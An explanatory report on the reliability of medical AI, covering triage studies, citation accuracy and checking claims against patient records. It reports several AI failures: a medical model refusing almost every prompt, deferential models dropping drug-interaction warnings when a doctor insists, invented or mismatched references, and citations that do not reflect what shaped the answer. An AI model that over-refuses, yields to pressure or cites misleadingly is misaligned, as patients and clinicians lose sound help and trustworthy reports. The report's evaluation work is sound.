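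A false claim is more dangerous when it seems to come from a clinician. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a study of nine models and more than a million prompts, in which models repeated false claims that researchers had placed in realistic hospital notes. According to heise online's *Medical False Statements*, the medical model MediPhi repeated none of these claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every prompt.

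### A doctor who insists

Suppose the model has advised against trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for the woman on warfarin and proposed fosfomycin. The doctor replies, "I've given that combination for years and never seen a bleed. Just tell me the dose."

A deferential model describes this experience as reassuring, drops the warning, and gives the usual dose, even though nothing about the patient has changed to justify dropping it.

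A more useful reply would be: "The drug slows the breakdown of warfarin, so the interaction still applies and I'd still choose fosfomycin. If you prescribe it anyway, I'd reduce the dose for her kidneys, check her INR within a few days and monitor her potassium." This reply gives the doctor the objection and its reason once, then a safer way to carry out the original plan.

Then the doctor writes, "She stopped warfarin last month. The list in the chart is out of date." The model should acknowledge that this new information removes its main objection, ask whether she now takes a different anticoagulant, and then address her kidney function and potassium, which still matter. Even if she were still taking warfarin, a laboratory report that the bacteria resist fosfomycin but not trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole could justify changing the recommendation, but the model would have to keep the warfarin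 warning and the INR check.

A tester can run the conversation once with the insistence alone and once with the new fact. The model should keep its recommendation in the first run and revise it in the second. *MedPRESS* tests only resistance, so a model that never revised its recommendations could get a perfect score.

### Recognising urgency

Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient's condition requires. Over-triage, the opposite error, wastes the patient's time and fills emergency departments. A training rubric can penalise answers that leave out emergency advice, as HealthBench's haemophilia rubric does.

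OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health service for consumers, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases in 16 versions each for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Their prompt required it to answer with a single letter, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department now, even if it would normally have asked a question first. On cases with one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that patients could safely monitor at home.

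The 51.6% miss rate for emergencies comes from 64 answers about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The researchers later tested stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health chose the emergency department all 128 times. Pooling the two sets would lower the miss rate to 17%, but neither figure applies to emergencies in general, because both depend on which conditions the researchers picked. In the study's published peer reviews, one reviewer wrote that the 16 versions barely affected the answers, so the test was effectively much smaller than 960 responses.

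The results on suicide may be more worrying. In one case, a patient with suicidal thoughts had identified a method. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 versions of the case that left out laboratory results and vital signs, but in none of the 16 that included them. In two other cases where the patient had identified a method, the message never appeared.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, challenged the requirement that models answer with a letter. In their own asthma case, three of five models chose the emergency letter in 0% to 24% of runs but recommended emergency care every time in free text. An earlier version of the paper attributed the failures to format rather than the models' capability. The team then ran the original 60 cases on six models and withdrew the general claim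 that natural conversation restores performance. The table shows under-triage on the four emergency cases behind the 51.6% figure (asthma and ketoacidosis, each with and without measurements).

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation and confidence | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50.0% |
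| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter only | 20.8% |

Free text now looked worse, but in the rewritten cases, every free-text answer that the graders marked as under-triage was only one level short, and the typical advice was to be seen the same day. The scale has no level for "today", so the graders had to choose between "now" and "within 24–48 hours", and chose the second.

The reply shows that the format changes the measured rate, but not that the models' judgment was sound, because each format produced new answers and the advice may have changed along with the scoring. The team also tested the kind of model that underlies ChatGPT Health, not the product itself. The original study shows that the product, as it stood that week and when forced to pick a letter, usually chose "within 24–48 hours" for an asthma attack that the study's physicians considered an emergency. A physician who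 audited answers for the reply did not accept that the emergency department was the only defensible choice. The claim that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies is unsupported, but asthma presented without measurements remains a concern, since the models in the reply rated it below an emergency in at least two thirds of runs under every format.

Prompting had mixed effects on how well models judged urgency. Fraile Navarro and colleagues instructed models to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must see the patient, and to choose one of four levels of care. With this prompt, GPT-5.3 Instant placed 90.0% of the 60 rewritten cases within the accepted range, up from 74.2% in free text, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's share fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. The researchers ran each case only once with this prompt.

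### When no safe answer can be given remotely

A model cannot listen to a chest or measure ketones in a chat. When a decision depends on such a finding, a good reply explains what is missing, where and how soon to get it, and what to do if the patient can't. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models in Fraile Navarro's study typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, seeing a clinician that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them.

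By a keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers in that study were conditional in this way. Many tests don't allow such answers. The *AIPatient Arena* prompt requires a final diagnosis and treatment plan at the fifteenth turn even if information is missing, and Fang and colleagues' benchmark requires a diagnosis when the turns run out. A model trained on conversations that always end this way could learn to commit to a diagnosis when it should refer the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose scripting the patient's replies in advance, so that a tester can score the advice after the model has asked its questions. Some of those scripts should have a referral as the correct ending, and a training rubric could reward referral in the same cases.

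The opposite failure is to refer too many patients. ChatGPT Health over-triaged home-manageable conditions in 95.3% of answers when the case had no measurements, compared with 34.4% when it did. Some of that caution may be reasonable, since a doctor without a patient's vital signs might also want to see the patient in person, but the researchers kept the same correct answer after removing the measurements.

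### When the instruction and the patient's interest diverge

The doctor who insists on trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is usually entitled to choose it. The doctor can examine the patient and bears the responsibility, and official sources differ on whether to avoid the combination or monitor it. If the model refused to give a dose, the doctor would probably look it up elsewhere and might miss the dose adjustment for kidney function and the INR check. The model serves the patient better by objecting clearly once and then helping.

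It would be different if the doctor asked the model to leave warfarin out of the discharge letter so that nobody queries the prescription. The patient and the next clinician rely on that letter, and no clinical judgment justifies the omission. The model should include the warfarin and tell the doctor that it has. Chen and colleagues' drug letters were also wrong because they would have misled readers who had no part in the conversation.

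Patients can also give instructions that work against their own health. Someone with chest pain may decide not to go to hospital, and a competent adult has that right. The model can explain which symptoms should change their mind and whom to call, without agreeing that the pain is harmless. Joy and Farhan's grader counts an answer as unsafe if it supports the patient's belief, even if the answer includes cautions. This rule is sensible for beliefs, but a grader might treat respect for the decision as support for the belief, and so penalise advice that makes staying at home less dangerous.

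## Linking statements to published evidence

A doctor who has prescribed trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole with warfarin for years has little reason to reconsider just because a language model repeats a warning. A link to the drug label gives the doctor something to check. But a cited source may not exist, may not support the statement, or may support it with outdated or weak evidence. Even a good source may have had no influence on what the model wrote.

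### From a collection of documents to a cited answer

Developers first choose which documents the software may search. The open web covers nearly everything, but includes pages that nobody has updated for years. A closed collection of guidelines is easier to vet, but lacks information on questions the guidelines don't cover. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025) tested a closed collection of NICE guidelines on 70 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 0.995 for keeping to the guideline text with retrieved passages and 0.348 without them. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with a specialised web search than without it, but worse than models using the closed collection. These scores probably exaggerate the difference in medical quality, because a model without the passages can give sound advice that the guideline doesn't contain.

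Software then cuts the documents into passages and looks for the ones that bear on the question. In the usual setup, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes, a neural network converts each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the question in the same way, and software typically ranks the passages by cosine similarity:

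similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the question, d is the embedding of the passage, and |q| and |d| are their lengths. A value near 1 means the two embeddings point in almost the same direction. An older method counts the words that the question and passage share, giving rare words more weight. It is good at finding exact drug names, but it can miss a British passage about co-trimoxazole if the doctor types "trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole", which is the same drug.

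Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, used a language model to search four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The model read summaries of the guidelines' sections and picked the relevant ones. On questions written from known sections, it found the right section more often than embeddings or word matching did, and it returned fewer sections.

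Next, the model receives the question and the passages, writes an answer, and puts a citation after each claim. Many systems cite a whole article or web page, so the reader has to find the relevant sentence. Zhang and colleagues told the model to copy a short quote from the guideline into each citation so that a reader can check the claim immediately.

The last step is to split the answer into statements, pair each one with its source and check the pairs. A simple program can confirm that a source exists and that a quote matches it word for word, but a person or a grader model has to decide whether the source supports the statement.

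### Citing while writing and citing afterwards

A model can cite passages as it writes, or software can find sources after the answer is finished. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, using a small Llama model for nearly every method. Two reviewers from a university library judged that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of outputs when citations were added afterwards, and in 69% when they were written along with the text. Citations added afterwards also usually included more of the sources that an answer should have cited.

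Citing while writing was more precise in one test. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, it scored 94% for correctness but included only 27% of the right citations (its recall), compared with 75% and 74% for citing afterwards. The 94% and 27% must come from different counts, because the paper defines correctness as the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which can't exceed 43% when recall is 27%. The researchers recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, but their evidence is limited to one small model and mostly non-medical questions.

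Whether software finds sources before or after the model writes its answer also affects what a reader can conclude. If software adds a source to a finished answer, the reader learns that published support exists, but that source can't have shaped the answer. A passage that the model was given before writing, and then cites, may have shaped it. A search for support is also likely to find some, even if other evidence disagrees. Given the statement "Fosfomycin is safe with warfarin", software may return the one passage that agrees and omit three that don't.

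Users of a chat program often ask for references after reading the answer. Kutluay and Kondil (2026), in *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, asked ChatGPT-5.3, with web search on, how to treat open fractures, then asked for three references for each of its 15 topics. Of the 45 references, 11 were accurate, 19 existed but had errors such as a wrong year or journal, and the researchers could not match the other 15 to a PubMed article. One review article accounted for eight of the 11 accurate references. This was a single session, so the counts could easily change on a second try.

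### References that do not exist

In some tests, invented references now account for only a small part of citation errors. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026) summarises a study by Shin and colleagues in which three models with web search wrote 270 cardiology reviews containing 8,050 references. Problems affected 11.5% of the references from GPT-5.5, 29.2% from Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% from Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of the errors were entirely invented references, while 77% were references with a valid PubMed number that belonged to a different article. A reader who checked only that the link worked would miss these mismatches.

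*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) found the same pattern in questions about rare neuromuscular diseases. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for citations, it gave 577 PubMed IDs. Thirty-four did not exist, 455 belonged to unrelated articles, and only 88 were relevant.

Other studies report more fabricated references. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, counted 7.13% of 2,736 orthopaedic references as fabricated, though their definition included real studies that PubMed does not index. Fabrication may also depend on how many references are requested. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, ChatGPT-5 fabricated no references when researchers asked for up to ten per query. When they asked for longer lists, it fabricated ten, or 17%, all of them after the eleventh reference.

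A service that copies its references from a database has much less opportunity to invent them. For *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed no fabricated citations but found attribution errors in three abstracts. If the citations were independent, the true fabrication rate would probably be below 0.06%, by the same 3/n rule that applies to dangerous errors. But the citations came from only 150 answers, so the real upper limit is higher.

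The audit did not test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a review of 11 early studies, lists as a limitation that the service can make errors of interpretation even when its citations are accurate. Answers contain about 33 citations each, so a clinician is unlikely to check them all.

### Sources that do not support the statement

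*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an automated pipeline, SourceCheckup, to measure how well the sources cited by seven models support their statements. The evaluation covered 800 medical questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of responses were not fully supported.

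*How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the pipeline. GPT-4 writes a question from a medical web page, the tested model answers with links, and GPT-4 splits the answer into statements. Software downloads the linked pages, and GPT-4 compares every statement with every page. A statement counts as supported if at least one page linked in the same response backs it, even if the model cited that page for a different statement.

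Three doctors checked 284 of GPT-4's judgments. GPT-4 agreed with the individual doctors 81% to 88% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (85.2% on average). It agreed with their majority view 88% of the time, but a majority of three is more consistent than any one doctor, so this doesn't show that GPT-4 was better than a doctor. The doctors also reviewed 110 pairs that the checker had marked as unsupported in answers from GPT-4 with search, and confirmed 105.

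The type of question made a large difference. In the 2024 version, GPT-4 with search fully supported nearly 80% of its answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, but only around 30% of its answers to questions from r/AskDocs. A single page often answers the first kind, whereas a patient's own question may need several sources. Newer models have replaced all the models in both versions, so these figures are a baseline for later work but weak evidence about current products.

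In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 14 newer models with a stricter rule. A claim passed only if it came with a quote that appeared in the guideline and supported every detail of the claim. The table gives results for six of the models as percentages of all the claims each one made.

| Model | Has a genuine quote | Quote fully supports the claim | Support found in the quote or the sections the model read |
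|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Claude Opus 5 quoted the guidelines accurately but often quoted too little to support the whole claim. In one answer, it advised low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy to prevent pre-eclampsia. Its quote covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12-week start. Across all 14 models, only two claims contradicted their quotes.

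For the last column, a grader model searched the sections that the tested model had read for the missing evidence, which raised Opus 5's score from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of the missing support was therefore in text the model had already read, and choosing adequate quotes seems to be partly a separate skill from answering well. GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher than the larger GPT-5.4. Explicitly asking for quotes that cover every point of a sentence helped most models but did not close the gap.

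The grader, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also one of the 14 tested models. Its verdicts on support agreed well with two of the researchers' (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81), and grading by two other models showed no sign that it favoured its own answers. However, the conditions were close to ideal, because a language model had generated every question from a guideline section that contained the answer. Support would probably be lower for questions that the guidelines don't cover, such as what to prescribe for a woman whose kidney function and other medicines rule out the usual drugs.

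### Four statements about antibiotics

Suppose the model answers the junior doctor with four statements and attaches a source to each.

| Statement | Source | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens warfarin's effect | US label for Bactrim | Yes |
| Nitrofurantoin is unsuitable at an eGFR of 28 | UK regulator's 2014 notice | Yes |
| Fosfomycin is an alternative for a bladder infection | NICE guideline | Yes |
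| Fosfomycin does not change warfarin's effect | Region Östergötland's product information | No |

All four sources are real, but the Swedish product information reports many cases in which drugs like warfarin had a stronger effect in patients on antibiotics. A doctor who trusts the last statement may skip the INR check. SourceCheckup would compare each statement with all four sources, making 16 pairs, and would probably find no support for the last statement in any of them.

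Wu and colleagues calculate two rates:

statement-level support = statements supported by at least one source ÷ all statements

response-level support = responses with every statement supported ÷ all responses

Three of the four statements in this answer are supported, so its statement-level rate is 75%. Its response-level rate is 0%, because a response counts as supported only if all its statements are.

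The gap between the statement-level and response-level rates depends on how the unsupported statements are distributed across answers. If four answers contain four statements each and 12 of the 16 are supported, the statement-level rate is 75%. If each answer has one unsupported statement, the response-level rate is 0%, because no answer is fully supported. If all four unsupported statements are in the same answer, the other three answers are fully supported and the response-level rate is also 75%.

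Unsupported statements seem to cluster in the same responses. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 with search averaged about six statements per response, and 69.4% of its statements were supported. If the unsupported statements had been distributed at random, only about one response in ten would have been fully supported. The actual figure was 54.3%, partly because the model gave no sources for more than a fifth of its responses, which left every statement in them unsupported.

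Bernstein and colleagues found that 49.34% of ChatGPT-5's references were correct in every detail, but only 8% of its responses had a completely correct reference list. A typical list had eight references, and a mistake in any of them made the list incorrect.

The response-level rate measures how often sources support every statement in an answer, so it penalises long answers. The statement-level rate measures how much of the text is supported, but gives trivial and critical statements equal weight. A hospital should also count unsupported statements about doses, interactions and urgency separately, as it would dangerous errors when testing answers.

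### Outdated, weak and conflicting evidence

A source can fully support a statement and still be a poor reason to act on it. *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a source's adequacy depends on its study design, date, patient population and the authority of its publisher. Checking whether a passage contains a claim does not assess these factors.

Models can also make weak evidence sound strong. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, a GPT model and a Gemini model drafted updates to a guideline on a rare lymphoma. Both described modest effects as practice-changing, and Gemini often presented early-phase results as the standard of care. A reader who followed the citation would find a real trial of the right drug, and would need to know how much an early trial can show to notice the overstatement.

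Retrieval does little to prevent this if it ranks passages only by similarity. A small study that uses the doctor's exact words can rank above a national guideline that words the problem differently. *ClinicBot* (2026) argues for ranking by the grade of the evidence as well. Developers can also remove withdrawn guidelines from the collection and show the publication date beside every citation. But the date alone doesn't show whether a source is outdated. For example, the limit in the 2014 British notice on nitrofurantoin still applies.

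Grading the evidence doesn't help much when official sources disagree. The British notice, the US label and the American geriatric criteria each set a different kidney-function limit for nitrofurantoin. Three answers could each give a different limit, cite the right document for it and pass the check. Yet a patient with a creatinine clearance of 50 would get the drug under the geriatric criteria but not under the label.

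A developer can tell the software to prefer the national guidelines of the hospital's country, as the ClinConsensus criteria do for China. This gives the doctor one usable answer but hides the disagreement between guidelines. When a decision depends on the limit, a better answer would give the local rule first, name the country and the measure, and add that other authorities set different limits. Each source's statement should then be checked separately, because a single citation can't support a comparison between two guidelines.

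The software can also miss important details when it can read only a paper's abstract, as happens with the many journals that keep the full text behind a paywall. Suppose a trial's abstract reports that fosfomycin cured most women with bladder infections, but the exclusion of women with poor kidney function appears only in the full paper. The abstract supports the statement "Fosfomycin cures most bladder infections in women", but it can't show whether the result applies to a woman with an eGFR of 28.

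Agreements with publishers can reduce the number of papers that software can read only as abstracts. OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* mentions content agreements with *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, but a clinical question may depend on a paper in one of thousands of other journals. A citation could state whether the software read the abstract or the whole paper, so that the doctor knows when to look further.

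### Invented references in the journals

Retrieval depends on sound published literature, and language models may now be making that literature less reliable. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2.47 million biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four large databases.

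According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The researchers suspect language models because the rise began in mid-2024, about when papers written with ChatGPT would have started to appear in large numbers, but they don't rule out other causes, such as businesses that sell fake papers.

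The true numbers may be higher. According to *Fabricated citations*, the team's letter to *The Lancet*, the audit kept only references with a PubMed identifier, so it would have missed invented references without one.

One paper in 277 is still a small share, and most of the references in a flawed paper may be real. But the rate was 57% higher in review articles, which are likely to be useful to retrieval software because they cover a whole topic in plain statements. Suppose a review says that fosfomycin works well in severe kidney disease and cites a trial that never took place. The model retrieves the review, repeats the claim and cites the review correctly. The answer passes every check of the statement against its source, because the review exists and supports the statement, even though there is no evidence for the claim.

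Finding this error requires following the review's reference to the original study. Software could do this automatically for claims about treatment, and could warn the reader when a cited title isn't in any database. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, so for now a retrieval system can't rely on retractions to remove them from its collection.

### Correct citations that did not influence the answer

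Suppose the model learned in pretraining that nitrofurantoin is unsuitable for patients with poor kidney function. It writes the warning from memory, then cites a retrieved passage from the British notice that supports it. The doctor can check the statement and rely on it. But if the model would have written the same warning without the passage, the citation does not faithfully explain how the model produced its answer.

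*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful if the model retrieved the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. Checking whether the document supports the statement tests only part of this definition. Citations that the model writes along with the answer may meet the causal requirement, but citations that software adds afterwards always fail it.

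The researchers tested Cohere's Command R+ on general questions with passages from Wikipedia. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor Penguin", which averaged two to four tokens. They added each phrase to the end of another document that gave no evidence for the answer and asked the question again. If the model cited the altered document for that phrase, it was probably matching words instead of using the document's content.

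When the model repeated the phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, 57% if the model had rated it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The paper describes this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, which goes further than the experiment supports. The 57% is how often the model cited documents altered to mislead it, and ordinary documents may mislead it less often. The experiment covers only one model, from 2024, but it does show that this model could cite a document because of a matching phrase.

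Another approach is to remove documents one at a time and see what changes. *ProvenAI* (2026) did this for a question about whether two film directors had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents it should have. But removing one of them had little effect, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations. This is a single example, and a document can seem unimportant only because another one contains the same fact. The same problem arises when either the kidney result or the warfarin is enough on its own to rule out trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) argues that researchers must look inside the model to establish whether it used a source.

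A hospital can run a simpler test on its own system by changing the retrieved text. If staff lower the limit in a test copy of the British notice from 45 to 20, a model that relies on the notice should stop ruling out nitrofurantoin at an eGFR of 28, or at least flag the new limit as unusual. If it repeats its old advice and cites the edited notice, the advice is coming from its training. When a guideline changes, such a model may keep giving the old advice with a link to the new document.

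Explanations of why a service chose a source also don't show whether the source affected the answer. OpenEvidence labels references that are highly relevant, come from leading journals or report new research, but a reference can have all three qualities without having affected the answer.

Training can weaken a model's reliance on its sources. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) reports that when a model controls its own searches, rewarding it only for correct final answers makes its reasoning less faithful to the evidence it retrieves. A correct answer from memory earns the same reward as one based on the retrieved text. The paper therefore proposes also training the model to be faithful to the evidence.

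## Checking statements against the patient's record

A guideline gives the eGFR below which nitrofurantoin is unsuitable, but only the woman's record can show that hers is 28. Statements about a patient therefore need a separate check against notes, letters and test results, which may fill hundreds of pages and contradict one another.

### From a text to single claims

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a Stanford system that automatically checks the statements in a text against the patient's record. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, first splits the text into claims that each state one thing about the patient. It splits every note in the record the same way, and software stores each resulting fact with the note's date, its type and the kind of clinician who wrote it. For each claim, the software retrieves up to 50 facts by similarity of meaning and shared words.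 The model then compares the claim with those facts, gives a verdict and explains it.

The verdict on a claim is "Supported" if the record fully backs it, "Not Supported" if the record contradicts it or backs it only in part, and "Not Addressed" if the record doesn't mention it. A hospital might prefer to separate contradiction from partial support, because a contradiction means that either the text or the record is wrong, while partial support may only mean that a detail is missing. A claim that the record doesn't address could be invented, or it could be something the patient said too recently to be in the record.

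In one example, a model wrote in a summary that doctors had intubated a 77-year-old man because of worsening septic shock. He had septic shock and was intubated, so the claim sounded plausible, but according to two nursing notes, the intubation was for a procedure. VeriFact marked the claim "Not Supported". With links to those notes, a reviewer could check the reason in seconds.

Splitting the text into claims can introduce errors. The model turned a sentence that listed several tests and several normal findings into the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had ruled out an infection around the eye. Checking whole sentences avoids this, but one sentence can contain both a true claim and a false one. Clinicians' own notes are also full of instructions, questions and fragments. In these notes, 19.8% of sentences asserted nothing that could be checked, compared with 0.4% of the claims the model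 extracted from them. The choice of model also matters, because a claim dropped during splitting is never checked. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, found that Gemini extracted relevant and correct facts from clinical notes, while Llama 3 extracted fewer and did so inconsistently.

### VeriFact's agreement with clinicians

The researchers tested VeriFact on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, a public set of anonymised records, mostly from intensive care, at a Boston hospital. Each patient had two accounts of the hospital stay, one written by the original clinician and one by Llama. The preprint lists 13,290 claims and sentences from these accounts, and Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) published a final set of 13,070 in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. Three clinicians from a group of 25 judged each claim or sentence, and the group spent 1,618 hours on the work.

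On single claims from the model-written accounts, clinicians agreed with one another 88.5% of the time, and VeriFact agreed with their consensus 88.8% of the time in the preprint. On whole sentences, the figures were 84.7% and 92.7%. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) compares the clinicians' 88.5% with VeriFact's 93.2% from the version in the journal *NEJM AI*. But the 93.2% measures agreement with a majority verdict, so, as with SourceCheckup, it doesn't show that the system is better than one clinician.

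Clinicians agreed much less about errors. Agreement fell to 34.0% on claims in model-written accounts that at least one of the three marked "Not Supported". Selecting claims that someone rejected necessarily lowers agreement. But if 34.0% is an average over pairs of clinicians, almost all of these claims divided the panel, since one pair in three agrees when the split is two to one. High overall agreement is therefore weak evidence of how well VeriFact catches errors, as it was for HealthBench's grader.

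The system also did worse on clinicians' own accounts. Its agreement on single claims there was 79.2%, even after the researchers merged the two negative verdicts. Clinicians wrote those accounts using information from bedside conversations and other wards that MIMIC-III doesn't contain.

### Supported by an entry and wrong today

Suppose the junior doctor sees the woman on 6 June 2026, and her record contains these entries:

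- 14 May 2024, general practitioner: "Atrial fibrillation. Takes warfarin."
- 6 October 2025, laboratory: eGFR 28.
- 10 March 2026, cardiologist: "Warfarin stopped, apixaban started."

Apixaban is another anticoagulant. The model's reply makes four claims about her, and a checker finds an entry for three of them.

| Claim in the reply | Entry found | Verdict on that entry alone | On 6 June 2026 |
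|---|---|---|---|
| She takes warfarin | General practitioner, May 2024 | Supported | Wrong since March |
| Her eGFR is 28 | Laboratory, October 2025 | Supported | Unknown, as the result is eight months old |
| Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole would raise her INR through warfarin | General practitioner, plus the drug label | Supported | Wrong, as she no longer takes warfarin |
| She has no drug allergies | None | Not Addressed | Unknown |

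The links for the first three claims all lead to real entries that match the text. But the doctor would guard against the wrong interaction and order INR checks, which don't reliably measure apixaban's effect. The kidney result could mislead in either direction. If the patient's eGFR has recovered to 47, she is again within the British limit for nitrofurantoin.

A checker that also retrieved the cardiologist's note should reject the first claim, but it might not. Chung and colleagues gave the judging model the facts with absolute dates, with relative times or in order of relevance. No format was clearly better, and they concluded that the model was insensitive to time. VeriFact's verdicts matched clinicians' more closely when it searched the patient's whole record instead of only the latest admission. The wider search helps it find support but brings in more old entries.

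One remedy is to date the claim. "She was taking warfarin in May 2024" remains true, whereas "She takes warfarin" has to be checked against the latest entry that starts, stops or changes an anticoagulant. The software should search for the whole class of drugs, because a note might say only "Started apixaban" without mentioning warfarin. For laboratory results, it can show each result's age beside its value and flag any result older than the hospital's limit for that test. A better reply would say that her eGFR was 28 eight months ago, that this rules out nitrofurantoin for now, and that she needs a new test.

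The same mistake can happen within a single conversation. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes how Fox and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then decided on a wrist brace instead. The note said that the splint had been applied. A checker that found only the clinician's first remark could have accepted this error.

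### What the text leaves out

Suppose the record also lists a severe rash that trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole gave the woman in 2019, and the reply recommends the drug without mentioning the rash. Every claim the reply makes about her could still match the record. Finding omissions requires starting from the record and checking whether the reply leaves out anything relevant.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to produce 450 notes in 18 experiments on the same 25 transcripts of primary care consultations. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript to find invented content, then checked the transcript for relevant sentences that the note had missed. A senior clinician settled disagreements. Errors were classed as major if they could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

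| | Sentences checked | Errors | Rate | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 12,999 in the notes | 191 | 1.47% | 84 (44%) |
| Omitted | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 | 3.45% | 286 (16.7%) |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that an invented sentence was more likely than an omitted one to be a major error. But the average note had 0.4 invented sentences and 3.8 omitted ones, so omissions accounted for more than three times as many major errors.

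Error rates also look smaller when counted per sentence than per document. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites a study in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant. The 191 invented sentences could have affected up to 36% of the 450 notes, given that 54 of them were in just 25 notes from one experiment. The two studies' results may therefore be closer than they appear when 1.47% of sentences is compared with 42% of summaries.

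The team used the error counts to revise its prompts. One revision added instructions to include important negative findings, such as the absence of fever, set a fixed format for medicines, and let the model mark a problem's status as unknown. Across 25 notes, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and major inventions from 4 to 1. In a version that filled in fixed fields for a record system, successive prompts reduced major omissions from 61 to 0.

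When the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, major inventions rose from 4 to 25 and major omissions from 24 to 47, probably because the list left out the context of each fact. Other changes brought improvements, but the team measured them on the same transcripts whose errors had guided the new prompts, so the best versions would probably make more mistakes on new consultations.

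A transcript contains everything the doctor and patient said, but a hospital record is less complete. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) split the physician-written discharge summaries of 200 MIMIC-III admissions into 33,522 facts and found that the earlier notes supported only 18.8% of them. The unsupported facts aren't necessarily wrong, since many may be plans made at discharge or information from wards whose notes are missing.

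Of the 6,301 supported facts, Llama 3.3 left 67% out of its own summaries, and the medical model Med42 left out 57%. Some of these omissions must be harmless. The models also included thousands of supported facts that the physicians had left out, and nobody rated which facts mattered.

To decide which omissions matter, someone must say beforehand what the text has to contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians list the key facts for a patient, and a panel of language models checks whether the summary includes them. For a reply about an antibiotic, the list might be current medicines, allergies, the latest kidney result with its date, and recent urine cultures. Software should look for all of these even if the reply mentions none of them.

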